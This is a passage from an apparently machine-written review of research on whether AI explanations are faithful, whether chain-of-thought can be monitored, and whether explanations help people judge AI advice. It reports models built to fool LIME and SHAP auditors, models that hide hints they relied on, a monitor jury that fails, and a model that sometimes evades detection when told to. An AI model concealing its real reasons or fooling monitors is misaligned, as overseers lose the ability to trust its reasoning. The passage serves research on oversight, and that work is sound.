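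Later work narrowed this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the network's gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test itself because its results depend on the images. If each picture contains a single object, a correct map may look much like an outline. The researchers made pictures that each contained a digit and a shape, then trained one network to name the digit and another the shape. Correct maps for the two networks have to highlight different parts of the same picture. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test.

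So the original experiment doesn't show that attribution in general ignores the network. But a map that passes the test can still give a wrong idea of how the network would respond to a change, as Bilodeau and colleagues found with SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

### A biased model that looked fair

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a model to mislead these two methods on purpose. Both methods query a model with artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues built models that detected the artificial cases and treated them differently. The models discriminated by a sensitive feature, such as race, on real cases but used a harmless feature on artificial ones, so the explanations made them look fair. One test used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants.

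A similar refund network might refuse refunds to passengers with cheap tickets but follow the refund rules whenever a case combines facts in a way that no real booking does. LIME would then give a good description of how the network handles these unrealistic cases, rather than how it handles real bookings.

This matters most when the organisation under audit controls the model. A developer debugging her own agent has no reason to expect such a trick. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. An auditor can also avoid artificial cases by comparing real passengers who differ only in the price of their tickets. She needs many records to find such pairs, but the network can't distinguish them from ordinary cases.

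### Changing the activations

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that readings of a model's activations can be misleading without an intervention to back them up. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They then trained probes to tell from its activations whether its reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing.

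That result may not show that the written steps match the internal ones. The researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its own reasoning, so the probes may only have detected the words in the text. A classifier given only the text did about as well as the probes.

The researchers then removed the variation along the probe's direction for "identifies a vulnerability" and let the model answer again. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. The step also disappeared from the reasoning in 13 of the 27 cases that had included it. These differences have borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051 and 0.034). They support a causal role for one concept in one kind of task, but they don't validate a whole chain of thought.

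### The hint test

For explanations in words, the most common test gives the model a reason that the researchers know about:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. The researchers keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

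The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 100 answers switch and the reasoning for 25 of them acknowledges the hint, the rate is 25%.

Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025, from tests of whether models' chains of thought mentioned a hint they had used to answer a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For a group of hints that included supposedly unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity didn't cause the omissions.

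In a related experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. It often argued that the wrong answer was right. Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived and the questions were too easy to require written reasoning.

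*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 newer open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of this variation. Models acknowledged the hint least often when it said they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%) and most often when it involved unauthorised access (79.4%).

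The higher figures don't show that models have become more honest. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and DeepSeek R1, which was in both studies, scored 74.8% in Young's. The rate also depends heavily on who grades the reasoning. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main grader and, for comparison, a keyword search backed by three other models:

| Share of switched answers that acknowledged the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three judges |
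|---|---|---|
| All models | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Hints that cite a professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model that writes "the professor says C, but let me check" has mentioned the hint without stating that it relied on it. The gap was 43 percentage points for one kind of hint, so a single faithfulness rate means little unless the researchers also explain how they graded it.

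A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the admission, but they may leave out their reasons simply because the task only requires picking one of four options. Either way, a passenger who sees only the airline's final message would miss most of these admissions.

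### Predicting the next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests depend on models falling for hints. If better models stop doing so, researchers will have no switched answers to study. Open-weight models haven't reached that point, since hints still changed 20% to 45% of answers in Young's study, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues also object that hint tests look for failures and overlook what explanations get right.

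Their alternative is a test of simulatability. Suppose a model answers that a patient probably has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then pick a second real patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two respects, such as age. Another model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will answer for the second patient. It guesses once with only the answer about the first patient, and again with the explanation as well. If the explanation reveals how the first model decides, the guesses made with it should be right more often than those made without it.

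Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30. A score of 1 means explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative score means they lower the predictor's accuracy.

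The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped on average, with NSG between 11% and 37%. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion as the explanations written for users. Results varied by subject, from 43% for predicting diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas.

To test whether models have information about themselves that other models lack, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is some evidence for privileged access, including for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write a chain of thought they could consult. But the advantage is small. The NSG was 35.9% for GPT-5 models' own explanations and 31.7% for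 other models' explanations of the same answers. Most of what the predictors learned could have come from any competent model's guess about the reasons.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The stated principle doesn't explain the swerve, but a preference for sparing women could explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

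When predicting incomes, models were more likely to give highly misleading explanations if the second person had a different level of education, but not if the person differed in sex, race or age, so the previous example shouldn't be taken to mean that models mostly mislead about sensitive subjects. Mayne and colleagues think most of the unfaithfulness they found comes from models' difficulty in putting complicated judgements into words.

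A high NSG can also hide a serious error. Take the faulty refund agent that never checks insurance but tells our passenger that her insurance doesn't cover a change of plans. Ten other combinations of facts differ from hers in one or two respects. Someone who takes the explanation to mean that the agent follows the three refund rules will predict nine of those decisions correctly and get one wrong, for a passenger who is owed a refund. If the same person would have got seven right without the explanation, NSG is $(0.9 - 0.7)/(1 - 0.7)$, or about 67%. That is far higher than any model scored in the study, even though the explanation names a cause that played no part in the decision.

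### Testing the tests

Researchers can test faithfulness metrics in artificial settings where they know the true reasons for a decision, such as the pictures with two objects and the models that Slack and colleagues built to be biased. For ordinary chains of thought, they can at best label examples as faithful or unfaithful and check whether a metric agrees with the labels.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares several metrics with such labels. One metric adds a mistake to the reasoning and checks whether the model's answer changes. Others reword the reasoning, delete steps from it, or make the model answer before it has finished reasoning. The table shows how well each metric agreed with the labels on a set of logic questions, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

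| Metric | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a mistake | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Reword | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Delete steps | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Answer early | −0.11 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Even the best of these agreements is weak, and the metrics rank differently from model to model. Making the model answer early was the worst of the four metrics for GPT-4o and the best for Gemini. One reason may be that each metric can give good reasoning a bad score. A careful model might notice the added mistake, correct it and keep its answer, and its reasoning would be scored as irrelevant. The labels could also be wrong, since whoever assigned them couldn't see the model's real reasons either.

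Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues that no single metric is enough for all tasks and applications. A claim that an agent's explanations are "80% faithful" therefore needs to include the name of the test.

NSG has its own weakness. It can fall when a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs, because no explanation can make such a model fully predictable. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, where they trained three small open-weight models to reason more briefly. NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models became less consistent. One model originally predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After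 training, the reasoning still emphasised glucose, but the answers varied more from run to run, and NSG on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Their more troubling result is that reading the original models' reasoning made the predictors 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate in cases where the model's answer changed between the first person and the second. The overall gain must therefore have come from cases where the answer stayed the same. These were small models, and Mayne and colleagues' larger ones may do better. But when a passenger asks "What if I had been ill?", the change should reverse the decision, and these explanations failed in such cases.

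### Why monitorability needs its own evidence

Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given behaviour from an agent's reasoning and actions. A company that wants to catch an agent breaking the rules may care more about monitorability than about faithfulness. If the refund agent writes "cheap ticket, refuse", a monitor can flag the run even if the agent had decided to refuse before writing that. An agent's reasoning could also describe exactly how it decided but be too technical for the monitor to judge.

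Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that training affected the two properties differently. They measured NSG and also tested whether a monitor reading only the chain of thought could tell when a user's opinion or a biased remark had changed the model's answer. The monitor mostly did as well after training as before, even where NSG had fallen, though it did worse when the chain of thought was shortened very heavily. A model can admit in one sentence that a user's opinion influenced its answer, but it must explain well how it weighs the evidence for a reader to predict its answer to a different medical case.

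Li and colleagues report the clearest case of a monitor failing even though it seemed to have all the information it needed. After the experiments on activations described above, they used a jury of three OpenAI models to judge the security analyses. They gave the models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and had them label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. They then compared the jury's labels with those of human experts.

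On 59 held-out cases, the jury's accuracy was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by labelling every analysis "correct". The jury also fell below this baseline for two larger models, and across all three it recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Requiring the jurors to quote evidence from the code didn't help, because they then rejected almost everything.

In one case, the model claimed that a program reserved too little memory because a special character inside the text would make one function stop counting too early. But the functions that copied the text also stopped at that character, so the memory was sufficient. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis anyway. A human expert who had the same information as the jury agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the task was possible.

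This result is limited to judging technical correctness, which is harder than noticing an agent write that it will fake a test score. When the jurors only had to separate correct analyses from the rest, they scored slightly above the baseline, though not significantly. The experiment still rules out a common assumption about monitoring, that a model with access to the reasoning and the right answer will be able to use them effectively.

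In a second experiment, Li and colleagues found the reverse. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of an authority's hint, but seven kinds of analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the effect inside the model. A simple rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the reasoning was faithful, or even that the monitor needed to read it. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone making a claim about oversight state which property it concerns and which steps in the argument they have tested.

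### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on the leading models, because companies rarely release raw chains of thought. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose five things developers should report, and compare them with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published up to October 2026.

| What to report | Current practice |
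|---|---|
| Whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and learn relevant details of the model's design | Limited access, for example in a pilot assessment by METR |
| How easily a person can read the reasoning | All three report something, in different forms |
| Scores on several tests of faithfulness | OpenAI and Anthropic report some results; nobody reports a full set |
| How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor | All three report results, on different tests |
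| How much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the actions | All three report comparisons, on different tasks |

No developer covers the whole list. Davies and Bearman also point out that most of the figures come from the companies' own private tests, so others can't repeat the tests or compare the companies.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Davies and Bearman add that, according to OpenAI, Astra can complete many more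 tasks without any chain of thought.

That last point weakens one of the main arguments for trusting an agent's written reasoning, which is that a model has to do part of its computation in the text when a task is hard enough. The argument still applies to tasks the model can't do without writing out its reasoning, but there are now fewer of them.

OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is reassuring if Astra behaved better, but a model that writes less about its intentions would also receive fewer flags, to the extent that the flags depend on what it writes while reasoning.

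OpenAI has acknowledged a similar limit in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes a measure of how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. Six days after publication, the company revised that section to emphasise that the measure counts only what the model writes in its chain of thought.

Other companies report mixed trends. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models but still considers the model's reasoning legible and informative. In its latest documents, Anthropic reports that unfaithful reasoning persists but is becoming less common in its internal tests, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version. A model would probably need such control to hide its reasons deliberately, though having it doesn't prove that the model does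 so.

### What would settle the dispute

The evidence so far comes from experiments that can't be compared. Researchers tested saliency maps on pictures, LIME on tables, self-explanations on pairs of patients, and probes on code. No study here applied all the methods to the same agent. A fair comparison would go roughly like this:

1. Researchers train several copies of an open-weight refund agent. Some have a planted fault, such as ignoring insurance, refusing cheap tickets or giving in to angry passengers, and some have none.
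2. People who don't know which copy is which explain its decisions with one method each: attribution, activations and interventions, the chain of thought, a rationale written afterwards, or a trace with repeated runs.
3. Other people read one kind of explanation and predict what the agent will do in new conversations, many of which the researchers choose because the decision should change.
4. The researchers compare these predictions with ones made without any explanation, and with ones based on an explanation that a different model wrote.

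Researchers would need to report how many faults each method missed as well as its average score, and to run each conversation several times so that they don't mistake inconsistency for unfaithfulness. Testing a readable agent on the same job would show how much performance is lost by guaranteeing that explanations match decisions.

If an agent's rationales predicted its changed decisions much better than another model's guesses did, that would be strong evidence that agents can explain their own decisions. If the rationales helped only when the decision stayed the same, developers would have good reason to treat them as a service to users rather than as evidence of how the agent decided. To be worth using, attribution would have to reveal the planted faults more reliably than a few well-chosen counterfactual queries, which are simpler and easier to check.

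However, planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, and an agent may explain itself better when it has no motive to mislead than when it has one. Mayne and colleagues leave open how those two situations are related. Studying this in the most capable models would require access to their raw reasoning and, for some methods, their activations. Davies and Bearman suggest giving such access to evaluators who work inside the companies or to an independent verification body. Until then, outsiders can run the full comparison only on open-weight models, and would have to guess how far the results apply to a model like Astra.

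## Whether explanations help the people who get them

Even a faithful explanation doesn't help someone who can't understand it or act on it. An explanation may make a person feel that she understands the agent, help her predict what it will do, or help her make better decisions with it. An explanation that provides one of these benefits may not provide the others. In the DARPA programme, for example, explanations helped radiologists predict an algorithm's answers more than they helped them diagnose the patient. Yet studies often treat evidence of one benefit as evidence of another.

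The feeling of understanding is the easiest of the three to measure and the least informative. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model and rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. Answers with neither averaged 2.58 when right and 2.81 when wrong. People gave higher ratings to answers with an explanation, but their ratings did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

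Some people also misunderstood what kind of explanation they were getting. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine took its responses as at least a partly faithful account of how it had reached its answer. The responses only gave reasons why the answer was right, not a description of how ChatGPT had reached it.

### Counting acceptance and overriding separately

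Research on decisions uses a stricter standard called appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that measures of trust don't measure any of these, because someone can trust a system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

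Suppose two airline employees, Maria and Tom, each review 100 of the refund agent's proposals, of which 80 are right. Maria accepts 76 of the right ones and overrides 5 of the 20 wrong ones. Tom accepts 64 of the right ones and overrides 17 of the wrong ones. Both make 81 correct decisions, but Maria accepts 15 wrong proposals and Tom accepts only 3.

If $p$ is the share of advice that is right, $a$ the share of right advice that a person accepts, and $o$ the share of wrong advice that she overrides, then for yes-or-no decisions

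$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,o.$$

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone spot a mistake. If it makes Maria 4 percentage points more likely to accept any proposal, $a$ rises by 0.04 and $o$ falls by 0.04, so her accuracy changes by $(2p-1) \times 0.04$. She gains 2.4 points if the agent is right 80% of the time, but loses 0.8 points if it is right 40% of the time.

We can roughly detect this by adding $a$ and $o$. Someone who accepts advice at random gets a total of 1, no matter how often they accept it. Maria's total is 1.20 and Tom's is 1.65, so Tom is much better at telling right proposals from wrong ones.

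An employee who accepts an agent's proposal might have made the same decision without it, so acceptance alone doesn't show that the advice influenced her. If she records her own decision before seeing the agent's, researchers can tell whether the advice changed her mind. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a multi-step procedure.

### When an explanation works as persuasion

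In many early experiments, the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised, so people could hardly improve on its results. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cite a study on spotting fake reviews in which the AI's help, including its explanations, raised people's scores from 51% to 75%, but the AI alone scored 87%.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME. For the law questions, it was a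 short argument written by a person. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right. On the reviews, they could earn a bonus for high accuracy, but not by always agreeing with the AI.

On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate when they also saw an explanation. The drop from 89% to 88% could easily be chance, and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

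The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less.

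They also tried giving arguments for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with doubtful advice but didn't significantly improve their accuracy, perhaps because someone who suspects that an answer is wrong still has to work out the right one. Replacing LIME's highlights with passages chosen by a person didn't improve accuracy either. On the beer task, though, 70% of participants who saw those passages found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

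Language models can write arguments more persuasive than highlighted words, which may make the problem worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that such explanations did not meaningfully improve people's average accuracy or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People's reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. They also took longer to decide.

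### Breaking the advice into parts

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch more mistakes in a piece of advice when they can see the separate judgements behind it. The 240 participants had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each looked at 16 listings and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave three verdicts on each car, one from the photographs, one from the written specifications and one from both. The researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts.

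Everyone saw the combined verdict. Half of the participants also saw the two separate verdicts, and half of each group got written explanations.

| What the researchers added | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points, a result that only just passed the planned test of significance. With explanations, people overrode wrong verdicts slightly less often. That drop could be chance, but each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment couldn't measure overriding very precisely and can't rule out that explanations made people more gullible. Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between how much explanations changed people's acceptance of right advice and how much they changed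 acceptance of wrong advice, and they warn against reading the result as better judgement.

Showing the separate verdicts did clearer harm, since the fall in overriding of wrong advice was statistically significant. Nearly all of that fall came from cars where the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, showing the verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overriding of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had designed the study so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, but participants had no way to learn this.

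This matters for systems that show an employee several models' answers, such as the one by Bandara and colleagues. That system is meant to make disagreement visible, but people may respond mainly to agreement, even when both verdicts come from one model and share its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what a conflict means for the chance of a mistake, but they haven't tested either idea.

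Participants who saw everything made the right decision 66.9% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every verdict.

### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) offers an account of when an explanation should help. A person who gets advice can accept it without thinking, do the task herself, or use the explanation to check the answer. She weighs the effort of each option against what she gains by being right. An explanation saves her little effort if the task is easy, and none if the explanation is as hard to follow as the task is to do. So explanations should reduce over-reliance only when the task is hard and checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task.

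Researchers tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI by giving people mazes with four possible exits. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and for some participants it also highlighted a path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path had no detectable effect on over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

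Further experiments changed the effort and the reward:

- Written directions ("left, up, right…") were no better than no explanation, because following them through the maze took too much work.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.
- People relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

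The account fits the other results fairly well. Highlighted words in a short beer review save little effort, since the reader can just read the review. The account might also explain a more positive result. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 4,302 people recruited online classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and AI explanations improved their performance. Radiology reports are hard for most people to read, so an explanation could save them a lot of work.

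However, the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, such as a path through a wall. The faulty refund agent's message to our passenger contains no such visible mistake, so an employee could check every word of it and still not discover that the agent never looks at insurance. An easily checked explanation protects the passenger from mistakes that appear in it, such as a wrong booking time, but not from a false account of how the agent decides.

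### Sources and contradictions

Providing sources is one way to make answers easier to check. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, each of which fewer than half of a pilot group had got right. Theta, a fictional system whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT, gave the right answer to half of them. Its answers came with an explanation, with three links to sources, with both or with neither. Participants got no feedback. The last column of the table is my calculation of how accurate people would be if Theta were right 90% of the time and they treated its answers the same way.

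| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Overridden when wrong | Accuracy if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Only with sources did people accept right answers more often than wrong ones, so only then did they do better than they would by accepting answers at random. People rarely overrode answers in any condition because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers sound plausible.

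The best design depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right half the time, and people were most accurate with sources alone. If Theta were right more than about 57% of the time, people would be more accurate on average with both the explanation and the sources, but they would catch fewer of its mistakes. Even then, an airline might reasonably prefer sources alone if a wrong refund decision costs much more than a few extra minutes of an employee's time.

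Links help most if people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may simply be more likely to click. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every language model's sources.

People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One of Theta's responses, for example, claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't added them deliberately, so differences between the questions may account for some of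 the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. For a refund agent, this could mean marking any sentence that conflicts with the result of a lookup.

### Two readings of the same 74 studies

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations didn't account for the differences in results between studies.

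People can improve a lot with a good adviser and still do worse than the adviser alone, so that result doesn't mean the AI's advice was useless. In an earlier meta-analysis, which Mishra and colleagues cite, Schemmer and colleagues looked more directly at what explanations add. They found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but found no further improvement when explanations were added to the AI's predictions.

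Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to Vaccaro and colleagues' data, which come from 74 studies, and asked whether people had a chance to learn. In only 10 of the studies did any participants find out the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues measured synergy as

$$g \approx \frac{\text{performance of the combination} - \text{performance of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

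When people had explanations but no feedback, $g$ was −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11. When they had both, it was 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. The second estimate comes from only 24 results, and the true value could be zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

It makes sense that feedback would help, since an employee who sees that the agent's refusals are usually wrong when the explanation mentions a family illness can learn to check those cases. But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

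A positive $g$ also doesn't show that the explanation caused the benefit. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every review. Participants who saw explanations did better than either the AI or people working alone, but those who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well.

Good feedback may be hard to get outside the laboratory. An airline's employee learns that a refusal was wrong only if the passenger complains, perhaps weeks later, and a passenger who gets a refund she isn't owed is unlikely to complain. The airline could have a specialist recheck a random sample of decisions each week and show the employee the results beside the agent's original explanations.

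### Developers and other people who look for faults

A developer wants to know whether the agent has a fault and where it is, rather than whether to accept one piece of advice. A persuasive explanation can therefore harm her in a different way, by convincing her that a bad system is ready for use. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. They also cite a better result from medicine, where readable models showed experts the effect of each input separately. The experts could compare those effects with what they knew about the disease, which led them to suspect that a model had learned misleading correlations.

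Attribution plots for single decisions are easier to misread, as the zero for insurance in the SHAP example showed. Developers can more safely treat such a plot as a suggestion for which input to change next.

Seeing how a model works can also distract people from the case at hand. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how a model reached its prediction could become less likely to notice its large errors. A developer who reads an agent's fluent chain of thought before looking at the booking may likewise miss a large error in the booking.

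For agents that learn from rewards, there is less evidence about how explanations affect people than about methods for producing them, and neither Terra and colleagues nor Ringer and Tokic tested their work on readers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of people working alongside agents, reports benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores. Bansal and colleagues found that confidence alone did as well as anything else, but the two studies used very different tasks.

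Researchers could also use planted faults to test explanations on developers, by measuring how many faults they find, how long they take and how often they report faults that aren't there. The DARPA programme did something similar with its sabotaged image classifiers. Asking developers whether a tool is helpful takes much less work, but the ratings that people gave Theta's wrong answers show that it might reveal little.

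### Matching the explanation to the reader

The evidence favours giving an employee who approves an agent's decisions short explanations that put each fact beside its source and warn her when the two conflict. A longer argument for the agent's decision will probably make her approve more decisions, both right and wrong. That helps only if the agent is right more often than she is, in which case the airline should ask what purpose her approval serves. Requiring her to decide before she sees the agent's proposal could also help. Mishra and colleagues note that designs that make it harder to accept advice without thinking reduce over-reliance but take more effort.

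The passenger receives a decision instead of advice, so over-reliance for her would mean accepting a wrong refusal. If she reacts to explanations as participants did in these experiments, a well-written message will make her less likely to contest a refusal, whether or not the refusal is correct. She needs the facts the agent relied on, in a form she can compare with her own documents, and a way to dispute them. None of these experiments measured whether people contest wrong decisions and accept correct ones.

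Developers and auditors need to compare the agent's behaviour across many cases, so counterfactual tests and searchable traces should suit them better than prose explanations, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

Most of these studies also asked people without relevant expertise to make isolated judgements. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and only two included subject experts or experienced users of AI. A more useful experiment would have airline employees review an agent's complete runs over several weeks. Some runs would contain visible mistakes, such as a wrong booking, and others a fault that the explanation conceals. The researchers would randomly vary both the explanation and the feedback. They could also reveal the agent's decision before its explanation, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026)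 does, to separate the explanation's effect from the decision's.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because an agent that works well rarely gives wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 35% in the share of wrong decisions that people override, researchers would need nearly 1,500 wrong decisions in each group, even if every decision were independent. Mishra and colleagues had 480. If the agent were right 90% of the time, each group would have to review almost 15,000 cases.

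## Checking decisions against rules and principles

Employees who review an agent's proposals miss many of its mistakes, so an airline may also want to check each decision directly against its rules. The tool it needs depends on whether a rule is about outcomes or about reasons.

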